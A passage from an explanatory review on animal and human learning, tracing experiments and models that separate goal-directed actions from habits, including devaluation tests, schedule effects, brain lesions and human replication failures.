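The route that doesn't require tasting is probably Pavlovian. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that one event predicts another regardless of what the animal does. According to *Motivational control of goal directed action*, the influence of food cues on behaviour depends on the animal's present needs, even if the animal has never had that food in its present state. By contrast, the animal has to learn the value that guides a goal-directed action through contact with the outcome.

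*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes an experiment in which rats saw a stick pop out along with a spray of salt water. Experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that produce severe salt hunger. When the stick next appeared, without any spray, the rats went straight to it and gnawed at it.

The objection to the T-maze also applies to the lever and the chain. A rat sees the lever shortly before pellets arrive and the chain shortly before sucrose arrives. Each object could come to signal its food and attract the rat, which would then press or pull it. Once pellets became disgusting, the lever would stop attracting the rat, and pressing would fall while pulling continued. This would produce the selective drop that Colwill and Rescorla found, even if the rat did not know that pressing produces anything.

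Responses of this kind can look purposeful. Blaisdell reports an experiment by Peter Holland in which a tone signalled food, but the food did not come if the rat approached the magazine during the tone. The rats learned to approach anyway. Like the pigeon whose pecking cancelled its food, they responded to a signal even though doing so lost them food.

The best way to rule out attraction to the object as an explanation is to use one object for both actions. In 1996 Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to push a single pole in one direction for one food and in the other direction for a different food. After one of the foods lost its value, the rats made fewer pushes in the direction that had earned it. The pole looked the same before either push and had preceded both foods, so any attraction to it should have affected pushes in both directions equally.

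Even if the feeling of leaning left had become the signal for one food, as a critic could still argue, that signal would consist of starting to perform the action, which is very close to knowing what the action brings. Hull's anticipatory reactions were similarly close to Tolman's expectations.

The effects of cues after devaluation are further evidence against the idea that devaluation works by weakening cues. Playing a tone that has been paired with pellets makes a rat perform more of the action that earns pellets. If devaluation worked by weakening cues, it should also weaken this effect. In three experiments, however, Rescorla found that pairing an outcome with illness did not reduce how much a cue increased a new response that had earned the same outcome. Eder (2016), in *Asymmetrical effects of outcome revaluation*, cites several experiments with rats and people in which a cue still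 increased responding for a devalued reward, although devaluation had lowered the rate of responding without the cue.

This evidence is less general than the evidence from the pole. *Cue-elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation* (Eder, 2016) reports that cues can lose their effect when the outcome becomes actively unpleasant. Illness makes a food unpleasant, whereas satiety may only make it uninteresting, so the Pavlovian explanation is harder to dismiss in studies that devalue food with illness than in those that use satiety.

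### Testing knowledge of the causal link

The matching test of the belief criterion, which uses free outcomes to weaken the link between action and outcome, is called contingency degradation. A common measure of the contingency is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

ΔP is the probability of the outcome when the animal acts minus its probability when the animal doesn't. If a pellet arrives in 5% of the seconds in which a rat presses and never otherwise, ΔP is 0.05. If the experimenter adds free pellets in 5% of the seconds without a press, ΔP falls to zero. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, but pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely.

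Colwill and Rescorla ran such an experiment in 1986, again with a lever, a chain, sucrose and pellets. After the rats' response rates had settled, the experimenters began delivering one of the foods freely while both actions continued to earn their usual foods. Blaisdell reports that the rats reduced the action that earned the freely available food but performed the other as often as before.

A stimulus-response theorist might answer that free food strengthens whatever else the rat is doing, such as waiting by the magazine, and that this competes with pressing, but it should then compete with pulling the chain as well. A better alternative explanation is that free pellets make the rat tired of pellets, which would make this an experiment on devaluation by satiety. Balleine and Dickinson's 1998 version helps address these explanations. Free food can sometimes depress both actions, but in their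 experiment it depressed the action that earned the same food significantly more. They also measured both actions in a final extinction test, when no free food was arriving to fill the rats up.

An omission schedule changes the contingency further by making the action prevent or delay the outcome. In a 1998 experiment that Nelson describes, Dickinson, Squire, Varga and Smith trained rats to press two levers for pellets. They then began delivering sucrose at random times, on average every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers postponed it. Rats that had earned only 120 pellets on each lever during training cut back on the lever that delayed the sucrose. Both levers still earned pellets, so the rats were responding to that lever's effect on the sucrose.

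Sensitivity to an outcome's value and sensitivity to the contingency usually occur together, but not always. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* cites an early study in which damage to the insular cortex made rats insensitive to devaluation but not to contingency degradation. Using only one of the tests would have led to the wrong conclusion about whether the insular cortex matters for goal-directed action.

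The definition in *Actions and Habits* (Dickinson and Pérez, 2018) requires the change in value to affect the action through the causal link between action and outcome, a stricter standard than passing two separate tests. The pole experiment is especially valuable by this standard because it changes an outcome's value and shows that the effect is tied to the movement that produced the outcome.

### Scoring a partial drop

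Real animals seldom stop completely. Imagine two rats that have learned to press a lever for pellets and to pull a chain for sucrose. Each performs both actions at equal rates by the end of training, which for rat A is 12 times a minute. The experimenter pairs the pellets with illness, lets the rats taste them again and runs an extinction test, with these invented results:

| | Rat A | Rat B |
|---|---|---|
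| Chain pulls per minute, for sucrose | 8 | 16 |
| Lever presses per minute, for devalued pellets | 4 | 12 |
| Pulls minus presses | 4 | 4 |
| Difference divided by total | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Rat A's pressing fell from 12 to 4, but devaluation did not cause all of this drop. Its chain pulling also fell, from 12 to 8, because neither action was producing food. The fair comparison is between 4 presses and 8 pulls in the same test.

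Subtracting one from the other gives the devaluation sensitivity index that Watson and colleagues describe from human studies. The two rats have the same index, although rat A halved its pressing relative to pulling and rat B cut it by only a quarter. Watson and colleagues recommend adjusting the index for an animal's overall tendency to respond. One way is to divide the difference by the total, which gives 0 for no sensitivity and 1 for an animal that has stopped working for the devalued food.

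A score between 0 and 1 suggests mixed control. If the two kinds of control add together, as Dickinson and Pérez propose, then a simple version is

rate = G × v + H

Here G is the goal-directed contribution at full value, v is the outcome's current value as a fraction of its old value, and H is the habitual contribution. If rat A would have pressed 8 times a minute without devaluation, the same rate as its pulls, and the pellets are now worth nothing to it (v = 0), then G + H = 8 and H = 4. Half of those 8 presses would therefore be goal-directed and half habitual.

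That estimate depends heavily on how much value the pellets lost. If they kept a quarter of it, 0.25G + H = 4. Solving the two equations gives G ≈ 5.3 and H ≈ 2.7, so two thirds of the pressing is goal-directed. The experimenter can narrow the range by offering the rat pellets after the test and seeing whether it eats any.

Some of the remaining presses may be neither goal-directed nor habitual, since a rat may also press to explore. Dickinson was cautious about calling such presses habitual. In a 2016 passage quoted in *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, he recalled that some of the rats' pressing in the early experiments had seemed unaffected by devaluation, "and we speculated that this responding was habitual".

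A group of rats that averages 4 presses a minute might contain only animals like rat A, or equal numbers that press 8 times and not at all. Separate scores for each animal would reveal a divided group. But Watson and colleagues suggest that even within rat A, each press could be wholly goal-directed or wholly habitual, with the rat switching rapidly between the two. A single rat's average rate cannot distinguish this switching from a blend.

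## When do animals stop responding to a change in the outcome's value?

The rats that Adams and Dickinson tested in 1981 had earned only 100 food rewards by pressing. In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training, giving some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before making some of them averse to the pellets. In the extinction test, the aversion reduced pressing in the rats that had made 100 rewarded presses. Among those that had made 500, rats with the aversion pressed about as much as rats without it. Psychologists call this insensitivity behavioural autonomy, and they usually explain it as a habit formed through practice.

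The number of food rewards a rat has earned seems to matter more than the number of presses it has made. The 1981 rats had also pressed about 500 times but earned a fifth as much food, and they were still sensitive to devaluation. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* draws the same conclusion from Adams's work, so its experimenters fixed the number of rewards each rat earned. They chose a total of 120 on the main schedule because that amount leaves normal rats goal-directed.

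Experience with the food can also make rats insensitive to a change in its value. Dickinson and colleagues found that eating the pellets while less hungry made rats press less in that state, but that this effect disappeared after long training. In a second experiment, they found that the change depended on how many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not on how long they had worked for them. When the rats ate more pellets while less hungry, they again pressed less in that state. Some overtrained rats may therefore still act on the value of a familiar food but need more evidence that it has fallen. This explanation is less plausible when illness has made rats refuse the food altogether.

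### Paying by the press or by the clock

Before 1981, three published attempts to show a devaluation effect on lever pressing had failed, including Adams's in 1980. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, point out that all three used interval schedules, whereas the successful experiment used a ratio schedule. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, so each press has the same chance of producing food however long the rat has waited. On an interval schedule, the first press after a delay produces food and starts another delay, and pressing more often during the delay does not make food available sooner.

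Rats press faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, so a simple comparison would confound the schedule with how often food arrives and how likely each press is to produce it. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams controlled for this in 1983 by yoking, which means setting one animal's conditions by what another animal has received. In one comparison, they matched ratio-trained rats to interval-trained rats on the probability that a press would produce food. In the other, they matched interval-trained rats to ratio-trained rats on the rate at which food arrived. Both times, devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats. This was true in the second comparison even though those rats pressed faster for the same amount of food, so each of their presses was less likely to produce it.

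A person's beliefs about cause and effect also depend on the schedule. In a 2001 experiment by Reed, people pressed a space bar in a fictional investment task. They judged pressing it to be more effective under a ratio schedule than under an interval schedule, even when the two schedules had the same probability or rate of the outcome.

### The correlation that the rat experiences

Dickinson proposed in 1985 that an animal learns what its action causes from the correlation between how fast it responds and how fast outcomes arrive. On a ratio schedule, the outcome rate Y rises in proportion to the response rate B:

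Y = nB

where n is the probability that a response pays. For an interval schedule with an average delay of t, a common approximation is

Y = B / (tB + a)

where a depends on the pattern of responding and equals 1 if the responses come at random moments. Suppose a ratio schedule pays one press in 20, and an interval schedule has an average delay of half a minute. A rat that doubles its rate from 20 to 40 presses a minute goes from one pellet a minute to two on the ratio schedule. On the interval schedule it goes from about 1.8 to 1.9.

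Perez and Dickinson turn this idea into a model of memory. The animal divides its recent past into samples (20 samples of 20 seconds each, in their simulations) and counts the responses b and the outcomes o in each one. It then computes an ordinary correlation coefficient:

r = cov(b, o) / (s_b × s_o)

The numerator is the covariance of the two counts, and s_b and s_o are their standard deviations. Suppose a rat presses 4, 8, 12 and 16 times in four samples. If every fourth press delivers a pellet, the rat gets 1, 2, 3 and 4 pellets, and the correlation is 1. An interval schedule might deliver 2, 1, 1 and 2 pellets in the same samples, for a correlation of zero.

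Long training can lower the correlation even on a ratio schedule, because a practised rat presses at a steady rate. If it presses about ten times in every sample, it has almost no slow samples to compare with fast ones, and the little variation left in its food is mostly due to chance. The correlation thus accounts for the effects of both schedule and training.

In the model, a habit strength, h, grows when food closely follows a press, and a goal-directed strength, g, depends on the experienced correlation. Perez and Dickinson add the two strengths because, in the 1983 results, devaluation brought the ratio-trained rats down to the level of the interval-trained rats, as though it had removed the goal-directed strength and left the same amount of habit in both groups. In their simulation of that experiment, g reached about 0.4 by the third session of ratio training but stayed near zero under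 interval training. With more sessions of ratio training, g fell as h grew.

The theory also predicts that the correlation will survive long training on interval schedules with a fixed delay. Animals on these schedules slow down after each pellet and speed up as the next one comes due, so their responding never becomes steady. DeRusso and colleagues reported in 2010 that responding remained sensitive to devaluation after extended training with a fixed delay, but not after equivalent training with a random one.

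The model is less accurate about response rates. It predicts that ratio-trained animals will lose their advantage in speed after long training, but they keep it. Perez and Dickinson suggest that the prediction fails because interval schedules reward pausing, since a press is more likely to be rewarded after a longer wait, and the model's habit system cannot learn about pauses. Experiments that remove the reward for pausing while keeping the correlation low have given mixed results.

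### Long training that leaves the action sensitive

Colwill and Rescorla's rats, which pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another, stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training. In 2010 Kosaki and Dickinson tested whether having two actions was the reason. One group of rats pressed one lever for grain pellets and another for sugar solution, both on interval schedules. A second group pressed a single lever for one of the foods on the same kind of schedule and received the other food free at the same rate. After 20 sessions, devaluing a food sharply reduced pressing on the lever that had earned it in the two-lever group, but had no effect in the one-lever group.

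The two-lever rats remained sensitive to devaluation even when the experimenters tested them with a single lever, so the difference must have come from their training rather than from having an alternative during the test. Rewarded pauses can't explain it either, because both groups trained on interval schedules. According to the correlation account, the two-lever rats remained sensitive because they changed levers about every ten seconds. Each lever therefore had periods with neither presses nor its food, followed by periods with both.

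This explanation applies only if the two levers earn different foods. If both earn the same food, it keeps arriving whichever lever the rat is pressing, so its delivery doesn't correlate with pressing either one. Holland had already found in 2004 that, after extended interval training on two responses, rats were sensitive to devaluation if the responses earned different foods and insensitive if they earned the same food.

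Animals trained with two actions and two foods can still become insensitive to devaluation. Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, trained mice on two levers for two rewards. Mice with short training pressed less on the lever that had earned the devalued reward, but mice with extended training did not. In *Duration-specific effects of outcome devaluation in temporal control*, rats pressed one lever after a 2-second signal and another after an 8-second signal, for different foods, and overtraining again produced insensitivity. Because the signal indicates which lever to press, the rats may do less of the free switching that the correlation account relies on.

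Long training on a single action does not reliably produce a habit. Jonkman and colleagues (2010) found that rats stayed sensitive to devaluation throughout 20 sessions on an interval schedule. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) found sensitivity after 8 days of interval training but not after 2 or 16. Some of that pattern could be chance, since each group had only 10 or 11 rats, but it is not what we would expect if control shifted steadily from goal-directed to habitual. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) reports that several laboratories have failed to reproduce an overtraining effect in people.

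Rats in Mark Bouton's laboratory received the largest amount of training without forming a habit. They could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing, and after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less when the pellets lost their value (Bouton, 2021, *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*). Rats that can press at any time may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses.

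The rats trained with a tone had earned food during only about half of the tones. When Bouton's group arranged for every tone to include at least one pellet, and kept the total number of rewarded presses equal, the rats did form a habit. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop attending to an action once its outcome becomes predictable, and that an action performed without attention is a habit.

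The correlation account has trouble explaining this result. Both groups pressed during the tone and very little outside it, so both experienced a correlation between pressing and food. If anything, the correlation should have been stronger in the group that earned food in every tone, yet that group formed the habit. The attention account also has an exception. When the signal was the insertion of the lever into the chamber, rats formed habits whether or not every insertion led to food. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* used a ratio schedule in which the fifth press after each insertion earned food. Rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but became insensitive within six.

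### Brain damage that removes sensitivity or preserves it

In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau damaged one of two neighbouring areas in the front of rats' brains, the prelimbic or the infralimbic cortex. Rats with prelimbic lesions were insensitive to devaluation even after brief training. Those with infralimbic lesions remained sensitive even after training long enough to make undamaged rats insensitive.

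Lesions of two parts of the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, also have opposite effects on sensitivity to devaluation. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine reported in 2004 that rats with lesions of the dorsolateral striatum stayed sensitive to devaluation after interval training that made other rats insensitive. In 2005, Yin and colleagues found that damage to the dorsomedial striatum removed sensitivity to both devaluation and contingency degradation. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* describes learning about an action's outcome as delaying the shift to habit, since damage to the dorsomedial striatum or the cortex that sends it input makes the habit appear sooner.

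Damage to one brain area makes rats insensitive to a change in the outcome's value, while damage to a different area makes them more sensitive to it than healthy rats. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. The first result alone would be weak evidence for separate goal-directed and habitual systems, because almost any injury might leave an animal too impaired to use what it knows. A general impairment cannot explain the second result.

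A rat given a permanent lesion before training may never have formed a habit, so its flexibility can't show whether a normal rat with a habit still knows what its action produces. In a second 2003 study, Coutureau and Killcross trained healthy rats until they were insensitive to devaluation, then temporarily silenced the infralimbic cortex. The rats became sensitive again, so they must have retained their knowledge of what pressing produced. This fits the review *The role of the anterior, mediodorsal, and parafascicular thalamus in instrumental conditioning*, which holds that goal-directed and habitual learning develop side by side while control of the action shifts between them.

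The infralimbic cortex may support well-practised actions whether or not they are habits. Shipman and colleagues, in work that Bouton reviews, gave rats extensive training on one response in one chamber and moderate training on another response in a different chamber. Silencing the prelimbic cortex reduced only the moderately trained response, and silencing the infralimbic cortex reduced only the extensively trained one, which matches the lesion studies. But devaluation had reduced both responses, so the extensively trained one was still goal-directed.

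### How a habit can become goal-directed again

Bouton's group then investigated why the first response was goal-directed after so much training. They found that it had become a habit, but that earning food in the second chamber while training continued in the first had made it goal-directed again. The response was insensitive to devaluation if the rats had no sessions in the second chamber, or if those sessions began only after the first response's training had ended. Free food in the second chamber was enough to restore sensitivity, even without a second response.

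Other surprises have the same effect. In one experiment, experimenters switched the usual food of rats with extended training from grain pellets to sucrose, or the reverse, for a single session. After the original food was devalued, these rats pressed less, while rats that had never had the switch did not. In another experiment, rats with an established habit got an unexpected half-hour meal of an unrelated food in the home cage just before the extinction test. Their pressing also became sensitive to the devaluation of their pellets.

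A change of surroundings can also make a habitual action sensitive to the outcome's value again. Steinfeld and Bouton trained rats briefly in one chamber, so that pressing was goal-directed, and then trained them in a second chamber until pressing became a habit. They then conditioned an aversion to the food in both chambers. The aversion reduced pressing in the first chamber but not in the second. Sensitivity also returned in a third chamber where the rats had never pressed, so the effect did not require a return to the first.

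The aversion can reduce pressing in a new chamber only if the rats have kept some knowledge that pressing produces that food. If the new chamber merely weakened the habit, rats would press less there with or without the aversion. Bouton therefore compares habit learning to extinction, which suppresses an earlier response in one setting without erasing it.

Bouton criticises Perez and Dickinson's theory for assuming that the goal-directed strength, g, disappears as the habit forms. The effect of the unrelated meal is especially hard for the theory to explain, because g changes only when the animal has both responses and outcomes in memory, and an extinction test provides no outcomes. If g had fallen to zero, it could not recover between the meal and the test. The theory could keep its account of how habits form, but it would need a separate memory of what the action produces, which a low correlation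 between responses and outcomes leaves intact. Garrett and colleagues (2023) show that even an agent that only plans could become insensitive to devaluation after overtraining, if it assigns the devaluation to a different situation from the one in which it acts.

### Two days or seven in head-fixed mice

To follow the same neurons while a habit forms, researchers need to hold the animal's head still under a microscope. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) developed a task for this purpose in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. Each mouse first earned chocolate- or vanilla-flavoured liquid food with every press, until it had made 50 presses in an hour on two consecutive days. It then had one day on an interval schedule with an average delay of 15 seconds, followed by either two or seven daily one-hour sessions with an average delay of 30 seconds.

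In the devaluation test, each mouse drank freely for 45 minutes and then had access to the levers for ten minutes without food. On one test day it drank the flavour it had worked for, and on another the alternative flavour. Among 27 mice, those with two days of training on the longer interval pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned (p < 0.0001), but those with seven days showed no reliable difference (p = 0.63).

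The experimenters also delivered food automatically every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait. Mice with less training cut back on pressing. The others kept pressing and so received less food. They still pressed more than the less-trained mice the next day, when no food was available.

Both groups worked on interval schedules, so the result shows that these schedules do not produce a habit immediately. Seven sessions count as overtraining here, but Jonkman's rats were still sensitive to devaluation after 20, so "overtraining" does not mean a fixed amount of practice.

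In a second experiment, with 39 mice, Manusky and colleagues used a virus to put an engineered receptor into neurons of the dorsolateral striatum. A drug given before each test inhibited those neurons. Control mice received the same drug but lacked the receptor. Among mice with seven days of training, the controls were again insensitive to devaluation (p = 0.26), while the mice with the inhibited striatum pressed less for the devalued flavour (p = 0.015). These mice also pressed less when pressing delayed the food. The inhibition began only after training, so it could not have prevented the habit from forming, as the early lesions might have.

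The second experiment also makes it unlikely that the overtrained mice in the first kept pressing because they still wanted the food. The first experiment could not rule this out. Its mice licked the food spout about equally on both test days, so their licking does not confirm that the flavour had lost its value for them, and the main check that drinking one flavour reduces its appeal came from eight other mice. In the second experiment, the same free drinking did reduce pressing in overtrained mice once the dorsolateral striatum was inhibited.

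## Does an insensitive result show a habit?

Manusky and colleagues needed their second experiment because a mouse that keeps pressing after a long drink may still want the food. Every devaluation test has this weakness. A selective drop in pressing is positive evidence that the animal knew what it was working for, whereas continued pressing is only the absence of an effect. In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine point out that calling continued pressing a habit means affirming a null hypothesis, and that an animal that is only confused can look habitual.

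### Other ways to get no effect

Someone who has learned to press one key for chocolate and another for corn chips might eat chips until they are full, then keep pressing the chip key about as often as before. They may have formed a habit. But they may also want chips for the journey home, have forgotten which key earns which snack, be bored, or think the experimenter wants to see a lot of pressing. Or they may have slowed down too slightly for a three-minute test to detect.

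Suppose that a fifth of the people in a study have formed a habit and that none of them respond to devaluation. Suppose also that 30% of the others fail to respond for some other reason. Then

P(habit | insensitive) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.45

and fewer than half of the insensitive people have a habit. If a better procedure cuts the 30% to 5%, the figure rises to 0.83. (These numbers are invented.) The value of an insensitive result therefore depends mostly on how well the experimenter has excluded the alternatives.

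Contingency degradation tests have a similar problem. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) considers a fall in ΔP, the extent to which pressing makes the outcome more likely, from 0.6 to 0.3. The paper notes that if pressing has no downside, someone who wants the outcome should press as much as before, because pressing still helps. Some researchers have nonetheless counted continued pressing after such a fall as habit.

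### One success and five failures

Research on people shows how much these alternatives matter. *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) reported the first laboratory evidence that longer training makes people insensitive to devaluation. Participants in a brain scanner pressed keys for M&Ms and Fritos on an interval schedule averaging ten seconds, while an abstract image showed which food was available. One group had two eight-minute sessions on a single day, and the other had four on each of three days. Everyone then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant and took a three-minute extinction test.

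The 16 people with one day of training pressed the key for the food they had just eaten less often. The 15 with three days did not, and the difference between the groups was significant (F = 7.9, p < 0.05). Ratings of the eaten food fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a failed devaluation is unlikely to explain why the three-day group kept pressing.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments that failed to reproduce the effect and found no reliable sign that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals when a signal warned of a mild shock to the left or right wrist. They practised for either 2 or 33 trials with each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. On average, students responded 74% less to the signal for that wrist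 and 2% less to the other signal. The amount of practice made no significant difference. The second experiment used unpleasant noises and up to 96 trials per signal. The group with the most training was, if anything, more sensitive than the group with half as much.

In the third experiment, 43 people learned which key earned which coin, seeing some images 32 times and others 160 times. During the test, each image appeared for only a second, which should favour habits, but people did about equally well with both sets of images.

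The last two experiments copied Tricomi's procedure without the scanner. In New York, participants with one day of training pressed about 1,900 times on average, and those with three days pressed about 8,600 times. Both groups were sensitive to devaluation, and the data were about four times as probable under a model in which training had no effect on that sensitivity as under one in which it did. A parallel attempt in Amsterdam also failed to replicate Tricomi's result. Based on Tricomi's effect size, 16 people in total should have been enough to detect the effect, and de Wit and colleagues tested 64 in New York alone.

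Three days of practice may still be too short to form a habit. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) points out that everyday habits form over weeks or months in familiar surroundings, whereas laboratory practice is limited to a few long sessions in an unfamiliar room.

The failures also affect how researchers interpret insensitivity in patients. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding after devaluation, and one explanation is that they form habits too readily. De Wit and colleagues think their results fit better with weak goal-directed control, since extra practice did not make healthy people similarly insensitive. If so, the test detects a real difference between patients and others but does not show that patients have unusually strong habits.

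### Habits within a day

In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (2022), Pool, Gera and colleagues repeated Tricomi's experiment in several laboratories. In their preregistered analysis, people trained for one day and people trained for three days reduced their responses by similar amounts. In a 2023 replication, Gera and colleagues tested participants in a scanner, in case the stress of lying in one had promoted habits in Tricomi's study, and found almost the same result as in 2022.

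Both teams then ran a cluster analysis on individual participants' scores to estimate whether they came from one population or several. The analysis divided participants into a group that responded to devaluation and a larger group that hardly did. Most people in both training conditions fell into the larger group. The teams concluded that most people form habits on this task within one day, which leaves little room for extra training to have an effect.

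This interpretation removes the main advantage of Tricomi's result. Her three-day group looked habitual when compared with a one-day group that had eaten its fill in the same way. If most of the one-day group was insensitive too, that comparison can no longer rule out that the devaluation failed.

### Money in place of food

Antonio Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that the devaluation failed for many participants. People in these studies know they won't have to eat what they earn during the test, so they may still want the food when they are full. Some may stop eating before they are full because they are embarrassed or want to go home. Smokers in an experiment by Hogarth and Chase kept working for cigarettes after smoking their fill, apparently because they knew they would want one later. Eating one food can also reduce appetite for the other, so people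 may respond more equally for the two foods even without a habit.

Their own experiment replaced food with money. They tested 123 students and excluded 16 who could not match each image with its outcome. The remaining 107 pressed keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount. The 55 students in the one-day group completed two blocks of training, and the 52 in the three-day group completed twelve. A message then announced that one outcome would now reduce their earnings, and the extinction test followed.

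The team had preregistered two predictions. The data agreed with the first, that the amount of training would not affect sensitivity to devaluation. Both groups pressed far less for the devalued outcome, and the interaction between training and value was not significant (F = 1.94, p = 0.166). But this is only weak evidence that training has no effect, because the Bayes factor favoured the simpler model by just 1.62 to 1, compared with about 4 to 1 in New York.

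The second prediction, that there would be a single cluster of goal-directed people, was wrong. Two clusters, of 71 and 36 people, fitted the data best. The team labelled the smaller cluster insensitive, but its members responded somewhat to devaluation, and their average score was similar to that of the sensitive clusters in the earlier studies. The insensitive cluster included 24 of the 55 people with one day of training but only 12 of the 52 with three days (p = 0.041), whereas more training should have increased insensitivity if it reflected habit.

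The cluster analysis has a flaw that affects all three studies. It sorts people by the score

(V_after − V_before) − (D_after − D_before)

where V and D are the rates of pressing for the valued and devalued outcomes. Like the unadjusted index for rats A and B, this score ignores how fast each subject normally responds. If pressing for diamonds stays the same, someone who gives up gold completely after pressing 0.3 times a second scores only 0.3, whereas someone who drops from 4 presses a second to 3 scores 1. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found people in their own insensitive cluster who had never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test. The same flaw weakens their comparison of the training groups, because the three-day group pressed faster overall and therefore had further to fall.

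The rest of their evidence comes from exploratory analyses that they had not preregistered. Before the test, each participant rated how pleasant the two outcomes now were. Participants who rated the outcomes further apart also changed their pressing more (a rank correlation of 0.32), and members of the insensitive cluster disliked the devalued outcome less than the others did. Because the ratings came before the test, participants could not have chosen them to justify their behavior in it.

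The team reanalysed the two earlier datasets and found the same relationship, with correlations of 0.20 in Pool and colleagues' data and 0.28 in Gera and colleagues'. Changes in hunger did not predict changes in pressing in either dataset. In Gera's data, insensitive people still liked the food they had eaten more than sensitive people did. In Pool's, the clearest difference was that insensitive people had lost their liking for the *other* food, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

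These correlations make it likely that some supposedly habitual people still wanted the food, but they don't show that all of them did. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the rankings, and one of 0.20 for about a twenty-fifth. A single rating is a crude measure of how much someone wants something, so the true relationship may be stronger, but the data are also consistent with some of these people acting out of habit.

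### The case for real habits

The change from food to money altered both the effectiveness of the devaluation and the value of the devalued outcome. Being full might reduce a food's value to about zero, whereas a coin that costs money has a negative value. In the simple model of mixed control, rate = G × v + H, the rate equals the habitual part H when the value v is zero and falls below H when v is negative. The same habit could therefore be visible in the food task but not in the money task. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues acknowledge that a control group devalued by satiety would have allowed a more direct comparison.

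They also argue that people who can respond at their own pace have time to override a habit. That would help explain why training made no difference, but it would also mean that many people could have formed habits even though few were insensitive to devaluation.

Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, dealt with failed devaluation more directly. Their participants swiped a trackball left or right to collect gold and silver coins. The experimenters then told them that the piggy bank for one kind of coin was full, and had them pick ten coins from a mixed display. The team excluded anyone who picked fewer than eight of the kind that still counted, so the remaining participants had all shown they understood the change. Even so, 53 of the first 108 healthy participants split their swipes fairly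 evenly between the two coins in the final test, and the team classified them as habitual.

A pattern of activity in the left posterior putamen during training predicted this classification with about 63% accuracy. This region corresponds to the dorsolateral striatum in rodents. The pattern also predicted behaviour better than chance in 36 other healthy people and 55 psychiatric patients. Researchers recorded the activity before the devaluation, so it can't have resulted from people's reactions to the news about the piggy bank.

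However, someone who didn't know which swipe earned which coin would also swipe evenly in both directions. Participants who couldn't correctly report these links afterwards were more likely to end up in the habitual group, and the team did not exclude them. When the team adjusted for measures from the task, questionnaires and demographics, the prediction from brain activity was slightly weaker but still better than chance. Putamen activity may therefore reflect a real difference in how people learned. It is less clear whether that difference is one of habit, since some of the habitual group may never have learned what their swipes earned.

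### Looking for the habit itself

A more convincing test would look for behaviour that a habit would produce but confusion or lack of motivation would not. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick and colleagues (2019) looked for a specific mistake. In their first experiment, 22 people learned to press one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar symbols and practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. When people could take their time, they mastered the new arrangement in about 44 trials, compared with 40 after minimal practice, so by that measure they had no habit.

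The experimenters then controlled how long people had to prepare. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared between 0 and 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds, people guessed. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, those who had practised for four days often pressed the key that used to be correct. With more time, they usually pressed the right one. People who had practised only minimally never pressed the old key more often than they would have by guessing.

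Hardwick and colleagues explain this pattern with a race between two processes. The old response becomes ready at one moment and the new response usually becomes ready later and replaces it. Leaving out guesses and lapses, the probability of pressing the old key at time t is

P(old key at t) = F_A(t) × [1 − F_B(t)]

where F_A(t) is the probability that the old response is ready by then and F_B(t) is the probability that the new one is. Suppose that after 0.45 seconds these are 0.8 and 0.3. The person then presses the old key on 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of trials. Half a second later the new response is almost always ready, and the mistake nearly disappears.

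In a second experiment, 14 people practised for 20 days and made the old mistake even more often when rushed. According to the model, this was mostly because the old response was ready sooner after practice, which left more time for people to give it by mistake. A habit can therefore look stronger in behaviour without being harder to override.

The race may also explain why de Wit's experiments found no effect of extra training. Most of them required people to hold back a response, and people can prepare a habitual response without starting it, so these tests could miss a habit. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) found a similar time course when people switched between two sets of learned responses. Overtrained participants favoured the more practised set when they responded within about 0.5 to 1 second, but this bias had largely gone by 2.5 to 3 seconds. Tired or poorly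 motivated people should make mistakes at any speed, so the time course is good evidence that practice caused the bias.

Neither of these experiments lowers the value of an outcome, though. Hardwick's participants wanted to be correct throughout, and only the correct key changed. Someone who briefly recalled the old rule before remembering the new one might make the same mistakes. Hardwick and colleagues also say it is unclear how this kind of habit relates to that of a rat that keeps going to a lever without being instructed to press it.

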